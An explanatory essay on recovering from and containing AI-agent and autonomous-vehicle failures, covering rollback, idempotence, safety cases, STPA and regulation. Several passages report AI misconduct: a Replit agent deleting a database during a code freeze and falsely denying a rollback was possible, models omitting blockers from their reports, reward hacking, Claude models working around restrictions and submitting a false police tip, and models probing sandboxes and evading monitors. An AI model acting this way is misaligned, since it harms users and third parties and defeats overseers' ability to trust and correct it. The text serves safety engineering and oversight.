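### Five hundred deliveries

Suppose the railway plans to close the level crossing next Tuesday. The company asks its agent to move 500 deliveries to Wednesday, email the customers and book two extra vans. At 9 a.m. the agent changes the 500 dates. It then sends 320 emails and crashes while sending the 321st. At least 179 customers still expect their parcels on Tuesday, and the company is two vans short for Wednesday.

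Restoring the 9 a.m. checkpoint would put all 500 deliveries back on Tuesday, when the vans can't use the crossing and 320 customers have been told not to expect a delivery that day. It would also erase every order other people had entered since 9. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) makes the general point that when several agents write to the same data, aborting one agent's task must not undo another's work. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records when the task changes something. A coordinating program could then find and reverse all of a task's changes, using saved versions where they exist and compensating actions where they don't.

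Starting the job again could be worse, because the 320 customers would get a second email. If the agent's command to the database was "add one day to the delivery date", all 500 deliveries would move to Thursday. The command "set the delivery date to Wednesday" is idempotent, meaning that it gives the same result however often it runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making a step idempotent if the system may retry it, and using identifiers to discard duplicate calls.

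The best response here is to finish the job, which requires a record of how far the agent got. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, logs each action with an identifier, a time and a status of complete or incomplete. It also records which steps depend on which, so that a failure triggers rollback or replanning only for the steps it affects. Even with this log, it would be unclear whether the 321st email was sent, because the agent may have sent it and crashed before recording it. Sending it again risks only the small nuisance of a duplicate, but if the action had been a payment, it would be better to check with the bank first.

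The agent could have prevented most of the trouble by doing the tasks in a different order: booking the vans, preparing the emails without sending them, changing the dates, and then sending the emails. Until the first email is sent, the company can still cancel everything, perhaps for the price of a van booking. After that, the company should normally continue, like a pilot who has passed the decision speed at take-off.

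### What a second action cannot repair

| Action | Nearest thing to an undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a file | Restore the saved version | Decisions people made from the changed file |
| Deleting a database | Restore a backup | The loss of everything entered since the backup |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read and perhaps acted on the first one |
| Completing a payment | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse or have spent it |
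| Disclosing a password | Replace the password | Whatever somebody copied while it worked |
| Disclosing a medical record | None | The recipient knows what it contains |

These actions are hard to reverse because somebody outside the system now has the information or the money. The company can restore its own database without asking anyone, but it can't give a customer back a day taken off work.

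Delaying an action can keep it reversible for longer. If the mail system holds each message for ten minutes, a monitor or a person has that long to cancel it. Payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no bank in charge, usually can't be cancelled once the network has accepted them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives designers a checklist for agents that move money this way. The checklist includes a reliable switch to halt operations and a way to undo or compensate for a job that fails partway through.

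### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

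The code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. Nothing in the software prevented the agent from changing the live database, so the freeze depended on the agent it was supposed to restrain. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, a mistake during development does not reach the live data, even if the agent misunderstands a freeze.

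The agent's false statement could have caused more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned data that he could still recover. People managing a recovery therefore need information that does not come from the failed component. One item on the blockchain checklist is whether the agent reads the actual state after acting, instead of relying only on receipts. In the delivery example, a separate program should run a short database query to count the deliveries now due on Wednesday.

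An agent can also mislead its operator by leaving something out. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the omissions increased in two tests and that an obstacle could be as simple as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, reduce the omissions substantially.

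Suppose the parcel company's agent has to check 500 addresses against a file it cannot open, and its report doesn't mention the problem. The dispatcher then believes the check is complete and has no reason to start a fallback. Better instructions are an easy improvement, but the company would still be relying on the agent to report its own failure. A program that checks whether the agent ever opened the file would not depend on the agent's report.

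### Research on undoing an agent's work

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built undo into *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. If a repair leaves the service less healthy than before, an undo agent reverses the commands, and the group can try something else. The design is meant to guarantee that a failed repair never leaves the service worse off. The guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time, that every command can be faithfully undone, and that each attempt uses a limited number of commands.

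On two sets of test problems, STRATUS's success rate at repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This rate measures completed repairs, so it does not show how often the undo step works. The result suggests that reversibility can make an agent more useful as well as safer, because the agent can try a repair that might fail and undo it if it does. The guarantee would not cover the parcel company's emails, which cannot be fully undone.

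Restoring one step is harder when people or other agents have built on it. If a dispatcher has assigned drivers to the 500 Wednesday deliveries by hand, moving the deliveries back to Tuesday leaves those drivers with empty routes. *DART* (2026) checks whether a rollback is compatible with later work that must be kept. It recovered correctly in cases where simpler local recovery failed, repeated less work than rerunning the whole task, and allowed no unsafe rollbacks in an audit covering five domains. Even 100 trials without an unsafe rollback would not rule out a true rate of about 3 per cent.

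Rollback also leaves the cause of a failure in place. A program that crashed because of a brief power dip will probably succeed on the second try, but an agent that misread its instructions may well misread them again. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on one of its Claude models in February after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks. It resumed from an earlier checkpoint and also changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn the same behaviour again.

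### Working around a restriction

Backups protect only the systems that an operator controls. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models acting on other organisations' websites during tests and internal work. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access control, and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

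Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of these behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". These were selected cases, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it should. Persistence is also part of what makes an agent useful, since most users want it to look for information elsewhere when a web page fails to load. But a broken link and a deliberate restriction can both appear to the agent as a failed request. Working around a restriction requires its owner's permission, which these agents did not have.

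In one of the cases, the model apparently had not met any obstacle before it acted. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a made-up tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and several other actions, but not submitting forms. As with the chemical reactor whose programmers froze the wrong valve, the written instructions did not cover the situation that arose.

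The police site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The larger system had contained the failure, but neither Anthropic nor the police knew that a failure had occurred. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company notified the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

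Anthropic could take a compensating action by telling the police to ignore the tip, but this helps only if it happens before anybody acts on the tip. If the site had passed it on, detectives might have spent weeks on a false lead. The consequences would have fallen on them and on the victim's family, none of whom had agreed to take part in an AI test.

Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Bot Mutiny also reports that the company built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but it does not measure how many unknown ones the tools would miss.

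### Faults that adapt

Most fault-tolerance calculations assume that failures do not change in response to safeguards, as is true of a worn bearing. Under this assumption, a monitor with coverage of 0.99 is expected to go on catching 99 failures in 100. But an agent that keeps searching for a way to finish its task may find the gaps in the monitor, even if it has no hostile aim.

Suppose a monitor catches each of an agent's attempts with probability *c*, independently of the others. If the agent makes *k* attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − *c*ᵏ. For *c* = 0.99, this is 1 per cent for one attempt, 39 per cent for 50 and 63 per cent for 100. If the monitor ends the task at the first attempt it catches, the agent can get through only on its first try, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. An agent that learns from each refusal would do better than the formula suggests,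 which is another reason to end the task at the first catch.

Anthropic introduced a monitor of this kind after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration. When the monitor detects that a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

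The company also advises testers to confirm that a task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when it is not. It recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as statements about the environment, because an instruction still applies if the environment differs from what the testers believed.

During training, a model may also learn to avoid a monitor's alarms without giving up the behaviour behind them, if those alarms lead to lower rewards. To avoid creating this incentive, Anthropic modified the version of its monitor that it uses in training. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its test environment and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's publicly available models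 did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, so how far a model adapts to the defences around it depends partly on its training.

Adaptation also makes testing less reliable. Engineers can expect a short circuit injected on a test bench to behave like one in service. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, engineers who rely on the results will overestimate how safe it is in ordinary use.

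Engineers can borrow methods from computer security, which has always had to deal with intelligent opponents. These methods limit what a program can reach, so that engineers rely less on catching each misuse. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it just by trying repeatedly. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, protects everything outside it in this way, much as clearing people from the ground makes a drone's crash acceptable. But isolation also makes an agent less useful, since an agent in a sealed sandbox can't email customers. Sandboxes can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had escaped one during an evaluation by using a previously unknown flaw.

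### Byzantine faults and copies of one model

One branch of dependable computing does allow for faults that adapt. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who have to agree on a battle plan although some are traitors, who may send different messages to different colleagues. A unit with a Byzantine fault may likewise behave in any way, including stopping, sending false values or coordinating with other faulty units. A system with Byzantine fault tolerance still works correctly if the number of faulty units stays within a known bound.

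In the standard design, tolerating *f* faulty units takes at least 3*f* + 1 units. With *n* units, the system must be able to decide after *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty units may never reply. Any two groups of *n* − *f* units share at least *n* − 2*f* members. Up to *f* of these may be faulty and send the two groups conflicting messages. To prevent contradictory decisions, the groups must also share at least one non-faulty unit, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. A system therefore needs four units to tolerate one faulty unit and seven to tolerate two.

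This argument holds however the faulty units behave, even if they adapt, as long as there are not too many of them. Copies of one language model can easily exceed that limit, because an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. Suppose a system uses four copies to protect against one faulty copy, and each copy fails on 1 per cent of tasks. If the copies fail independently, two or more fail together on about 0.06 per cent of tasks. If half of each copy's failures come from inputs that affect all four, the figure rises to about 0.5 per cent. All four may also fail at once if they read a document in which an attacker has planted instructions to mislead that model. Using different models helps, but their errors are correlated too, which limits the benefit.

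Byzantine fault tolerance also requires a definition of correct behaviour. A bank balance has one right value, so a unit that reports a different value is faulty. But two agents that are both working correctly may choose different vans for the same parcels or word an apology differently, so a disagreement in a vote doesn't show that either is faulty.

For the parcel company, safeguards that fail for different reasons would be more useful than a vote among copies of the agent. The agent can propose refunds, while a fixed rule rejects any refund larger than the customer's payment and the bank limits the daily total. The company can also require a person's approval before the agent does something it cannot undo. One person can't carefully read 500 emails, but can check the template, the number of recipients and a few addresses before the first email goes out.

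## How can anyone show that the surrounding system is good enough?

The parcel company now relies on fixed rules and a person's approval to contain its office agent, and on a decision line, an alarm and a dispatcher to contain its vans. The railway or an insurer could reasonably ask how the company knows these safeguards work. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, companies usually answer with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and place.

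### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form of a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a dispatcher reaches the signaller within 100 seconds". Evidence establishes a fact, such as the times recorded in drills. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument would be that a drill is enough like a real emergency for the recorded times to apply to both. Writers can easily leave the argument unstated, and it is often the easiest part to dispute.

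When a safety case relies on the surrounding system, some of its claims are about people outside the company. The case then has to identify who will act, give reasons to believe they can, and specify what would end the arrangement. A short case for a van stranded on the level crossing might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van raises an alarm that names the crossing, 99 times in 100 | 299 injected faults without a miss | The mobile network works | A power cut at the nearest mast |
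| A dispatcher then reaches the signaller within 100 seconds, 95 times in 100 | Timed drills | A dispatcher is free | Several vans stop at once |
| The signaller can stop any train with two minutes' warning | The railway's braking calculations | Trains keep to today's speed limit | The railway raises the limit |
| A crew removes the van within 20 minutes | A contract and past arrival times | The roads are open | A flood or a traffic jam |

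All four claims can be true and the van can still be in serious danger. The dispatcher's 100 seconds and the signaller's two minutes add up to 220 seconds. If a train passes every 30 minutes and the van gets stuck at a random moment, there is a 12 per cent chance that the next train is too close for anyone to stop. In the 6 per cent of cases where the alarm or the dispatcher fails, the chance of a collision is two in three, as before. The total is

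0.94 × 0.12 + 0.06 × 0.67 ≈ 0.15.

So the alarm, the dispatcher and the signaller together reduce the risk by a factor of about 4, while chemical engineers normally expect a single layer of protection to reduce risk by a factor of at least 10.

The table omits the premise that no train is close when the van gets stuck, and most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that this premise is false. The company can reduce this risk by holding vans at the decision line whenever a train is due within four minutes. About one van in eight would have to wait, and the chance of a collision after a stranding would fall below 4 per cent.

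The case then depends on the dispatcher knowing when trains are due. The dispatcher might use the passenger timetable, but it leaves out freight trains, and the tank wagons in the siding suggest that freight trains use this line. Only the railway knows when all the trains are due. This is now the weakest premise, because the company cannot ensure by itself that the dispatcher has the right times, and it might not notice when they are wrong. The company could ask the railway for live train times and check them against footage from a camera at the crossing for a month.

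Software updates cause a similar problem. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case changes little once engineers have validated the design, whereas an AI system may depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. They therefore want developers to keep updating the case with results from testing and operation. The last column of the table lists events that can prompt a review. For example, if the van's maker releases software that makes its vans brake earlier near obstacles, they may stop on the crossing more often.

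### Analysing one instruction

Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is designed to find problems like the missing premise. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give a needed one. Leveson and John Thomas divide the method into four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The example here is the instruction "proceed", which a dispatcher sends to a van waiting at the decision line.

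The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses here are deaths, injuries and ambulance delays. One hazard is a van on the rails when a train could reach it, so a van must not enter the crossing unless it can leave.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. The dispatcher instructs the van's software, which controls the motor and brakes and sends camera images back. The signaller controls the trains. The drawing has no arrow from the signaller to the dispatcher, so the analyst can already see that the dispatcher will approve crossings without knowing about trains.

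In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which the instruction could be unsafe.

| How "proceed" can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher does not give it when it is needed | The van waits at the line with an ambulance behind it |
| The dispatcher gives it when it does harm | A lorry is standing in the space beyond the crossing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dispatcher relies on an image 20 seconds old, and the barriers have since begun to close |
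| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The dispatcher cancels it when the van is already on the rails |

The fourth step is to work out how each of these could happen. A dispatcher might cancel the instruction because the company has taught its staff that stopping a van is always the cautious choice. The van then stops on the rails, even though every part has worked and the dispatcher has followed the training. Or the dispatcher may think the van's request is about whether the road ahead is clear, while the software treats "proceed" as confirmation that no train is coming either, so nobody has checked for trains. The analyst turns these scenarios into requirements. For example, permission to cross could expire after five seconds, and a van already past the line could ignore a cancellation until it is clear of the rails.

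In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component, the ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. They would consider a frozen camera image, a lost radio link, a crashed console and a stuck brake. Both FMEA and STPA would probably find the frozen image, since it can lead a dispatcher to approve a crossing too late. FMEA would normally miss the cancellation on the rails because no component fails. But it is better at finding a connector that corrodes in road salt, and engineers can attach a failure rate to each entry. STPA produces no probabilities, and the calculation for the stranded van needed several.

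Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in comparisons it found all the causes that older methods had found, and many more. A longer list of causes does not show how much safer a system becomes. The results also depend on who draws the control structure. An analyst who leaves out the railway will miss the same premise that the company missed. The company should use both methods and ask the signaller to check the drawing.

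### Why past recoveries predict poorly

The company could also point to its record. If its control room has dealt with every stuck van for three years, that seems like direct evidence that the arrangement works. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, explains what different such measures can and cannot predict.

Some measures describe how well a system performed during disturbances, such as the share of deliveries a company completed during a stormy winter. Others give the largest disturbance a system can tolerate, such as three vans stuck at once. Engineers can often determine this limit from a design, and it usually still holds in new surroundings, but it does not describe how well the system handles smaller disturbances.

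Coverage, here the probability that the whole system copes with a disturbance, seems to be the most useful metric for prediction, because engineers could measure it in a laboratory and combine it with the number of disturbances on the road. Strigini objects that coverage depends on the kind of disturbance, so a figure measured on one mix of disturbances may be wrong for another.

| | Copes with one stuck van | Copes with several at once | Overall, if 5% of events involve several vans | Overall, if 50% do |
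|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room A | 99% | 60% | 97% | 80% |
| Control room B | 95% | 90% | 95% | 93% |

A has the better record after an ordinary year, but B does much better in a year of storms and power cuts. Strigini adds that disturbances have no single scale of severity, so a system that copes with one environment may fail in another that seems milder.

The organisation also changes. Its procedures and job titles may be the same as three years ago, but experienced people have left, and a long period without accidents may have made those who stayed less alert.

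Waymo used its record in this way in July 2026, after the Independence Day traffic jams in San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" and wanted companies to prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds. According to KQED, a Waymo spokesperson replied that the company had successfully supported the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those events are relevant because they also drew crowds, but they are weak evidence about how the cars would handle a crowd that overloads the phone network, and even weaker evidence about an earthquake.

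Because past results predict poorly, some researchers measure qualities they believe make an organisation resilient, such as management's commitment to safety or how well prepared its staff are. Strigini describes a large study of ships that measured safety culture through anonymous surveys and compared the results with accident records. Such indicators might give early warning of trouble, but a manager cannot use them to decide, for example, how much power to give junior staff. People may also improve the indicator without improving safety. If a regulator judges a company by how fast it answers the phone, the company can answer at once and put the caller on hold.

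Strigini also discusses David Woods and John Wreathall's comparison of an organisation to a metal bar under tension. Up to a point, the organisation stretches evenly, as when hospital staff work longer hours to treat more patients. Beyond that point, it must reorganise or fail. Woods and Wreathall stress that the organisation must recognise when it has reached that point. How long this takes can sometimes be measured. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's requests for help rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service 55 minutes later.

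A system can be safe by avoiding problems as well as by recovering from them. In one of Strigini's examples, one computer is shielded against electrical noise and hardly ever fails, while another fails often but usually recovers. If noise is the only threat, the shielded computer is the better choice. Similarly, a van that never uses the crossing doesn't need a plan for getting off it.

### Fault injection and drills

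A company that cannot rely on its record can deliberately cause disturbances. Engineers call this fault injection when they do it to equipment, and an emergency drill does much the same to an organisation. In software, a test program can feed false positions to a simulated van thousands of times in a night and count how often the van stops before the rails.

Adding people makes the test more realistic, but the company can run far fewer trials. If *n* independent drills all succeed, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the response works at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of the time. Ten successes support a claim of only 74 per cent. The 95 per cent success rate in the safety case requires 59 successes in a row, or about seven for each of the company's eight dispatchers. The company could run that many drills of a timed phone call, but no railway will close its line 59 times for a parcel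 company's drills.

One closure would still be worth requesting. On a quiet night, the company could park a real van on the crossing, cover its satellite antenna, and leave the response to whichever dispatcher and signaller are on duty. The recovery crew would drive out from its depot, and the organisers could then add a second fault, such as an engaged phone line. A single drill does little to establish a success rate, but it can reveal a missing premise. For instance, the crew might discover that its lorry can reach the van only from the far side of the closed barriers.

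Strigini warns that drills can make a system look worse or better than it is. To save time, organisers pack many disturbances into one day, which tires people and may overwhelm recovery processes that would work at a normal pace. People who expect a drill may also respond faster than usual. Some injected faults will seem unfair because the designers have already made them very unlikely. Strigini still sees some value in including them, because they give some information about how the system would respond if the designers were wrong.

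A drill also has to put the right load on the system. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined emergency, might reveal that the company and the railway each expect the other to call an ambulance. But to find out that San Francisco's dispatchers could spend up to 53 minutes on the line to Waymo, several dispatchers would have had to call at once while Waymo's assistants were already busy with hundreds of cars.

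### Fewer crashes and delayed ambulances

Waymo could object that all this focuses on rare events, while by its own count its cars have 88 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of AI systems often have to argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces. That comparison suits robotaxis, because the realistic alternative to most robotaxi rides is a car with a human driver.

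If human drivers would have had 100 such crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had 12, or 88 fewer. If one badly delayed ambulance in 100 leads to equally serious harm, a rate invented for this example, the cars would have to badly delay 8,800 ambulances to cancel that benefit. The city's records for the evening of the blackout contain 42 incidents of all kinds. The true rate would have to be much higher than one in 100 to change the conclusion. Human drivers also block ambulances, and a fair comparison would count those delays too.

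However, nobody can make that comparison properly, because the crash figure leaves out delays. It would not include a patient who died while an ambulance waited behind a stopped robotaxi. Federal data have the same gap. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, but the underlying reporting order covers only crashes. Annual averages can also hide the worst days. Waymo avoids crashes throughout the year, but its cars caused many of their obstructions within a few hours, when the emergency services were busiest.

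Both sides have a good point, but they are answering different questions. The crash figure is a strong reason to let the cars drive. If it is right, a regulator that removed them after every obstruction would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But the figure doesn't justify a slow hotline, because a company can have few crashes and also answer calls quickly. To decide whether the support is good enough, a regulator should compare Waymo's current service with the same service plus better support.

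### What the rules now require

California has gone furthest in regulating that support. Its law AB 1777, available on FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026. A company operating driverless cars must run a free telephone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's cars and be able to immobilise a car, have it moved, or let an official move it. Each vehicle, except heavy goods vehicles, must also have a voice link with the same time limit. If officials order cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

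This is a large improvement on the waits during the blackout, but the law sets a time limit only for answering the call, not for clearing the street. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order, and a car stuck in a traffic jam cannot obey that order. The law's list of officials who may use the line includes dispatchers, police and first responders but is open-ended, so it is unclear whether a railway signaller would qualify.

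The state had already adopted new regulations in April. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles at each stage and prepare a safety case. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a serious injury show only that the rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, so most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case must cover how quickly remote assistants respond, the average and longest communication delays, and how the company tests its plans for incidents. The department suggests testing those plans with simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. Expected fleet size is optional, although it determines how many cars can call for help at once. California DMV's *Deployment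 of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an updated case when a company wants to change its operating limits, and outside experts may review it.

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", but these include a stop in a traffic lane only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. During the blackout, more than 96 per cent of Waymo's long stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so nearly all of them would probably go unreported in this category. Even a stop that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes could be left out if the car then drove on by itself.

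Texas requires less. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed a state authorisation to operate automated vehicles commercially, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. To get one, a company certifies that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition after a system failure and that the state's public safety department has received its plan for dealing with first responders (TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* lists the conditions). The company certifies this itself, and the department's receipt of a plan doesn't show that the plan is good. Members of the public can complain, but The Dallas Express reports that the state is unlikely to act unless a vehicle's behaviour could cause serious injury or death. Blocking an ambulance might meet that threshold, but blocking a bus would not. This approach is cheap and quick for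 companies, and most of the checking happens only after something has gone wrong.

No comparable federal duty exists yet. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that NHTSA's July letter about interference with emergency crews set no performance standard. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would apply limits of 30 seconds and two minutes nationwide, with civil penalties. The United States also voted in June for the United Nations' global rules on driverless vehicles. The draft of those rules required a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment.

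China's government responded to the Wuhan outage in April 2026 by suspending new permits for highly automated vehicles, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new trials or enter more cities, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped. Regulators had also frozen approvals in late 2024, after residents protested that robotaxis threatened taxi drivers' jobs (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026)). AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities have since begun issuing permits again. A freeze quickly limits how many cars can fail together and gives every company a reason to care about its competitors' backups. But it also penalises companies whose cars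 kept working, and it sets no standard for how good their support has to be.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Neither article applies directly to driverless cars or drones, which have their own EU laws, but the European Commission must take both articles into account when it writes rules on AI under those laws.

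Companies do not have to comply with either article yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act itself lists, such as AI safety components for managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

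When they do apply, a training certificate will be weak evidence that staff can resist automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored much lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. A hospital could get better evidence by planting errors in the AI's output on old cases and counting how many its own doctors catch.
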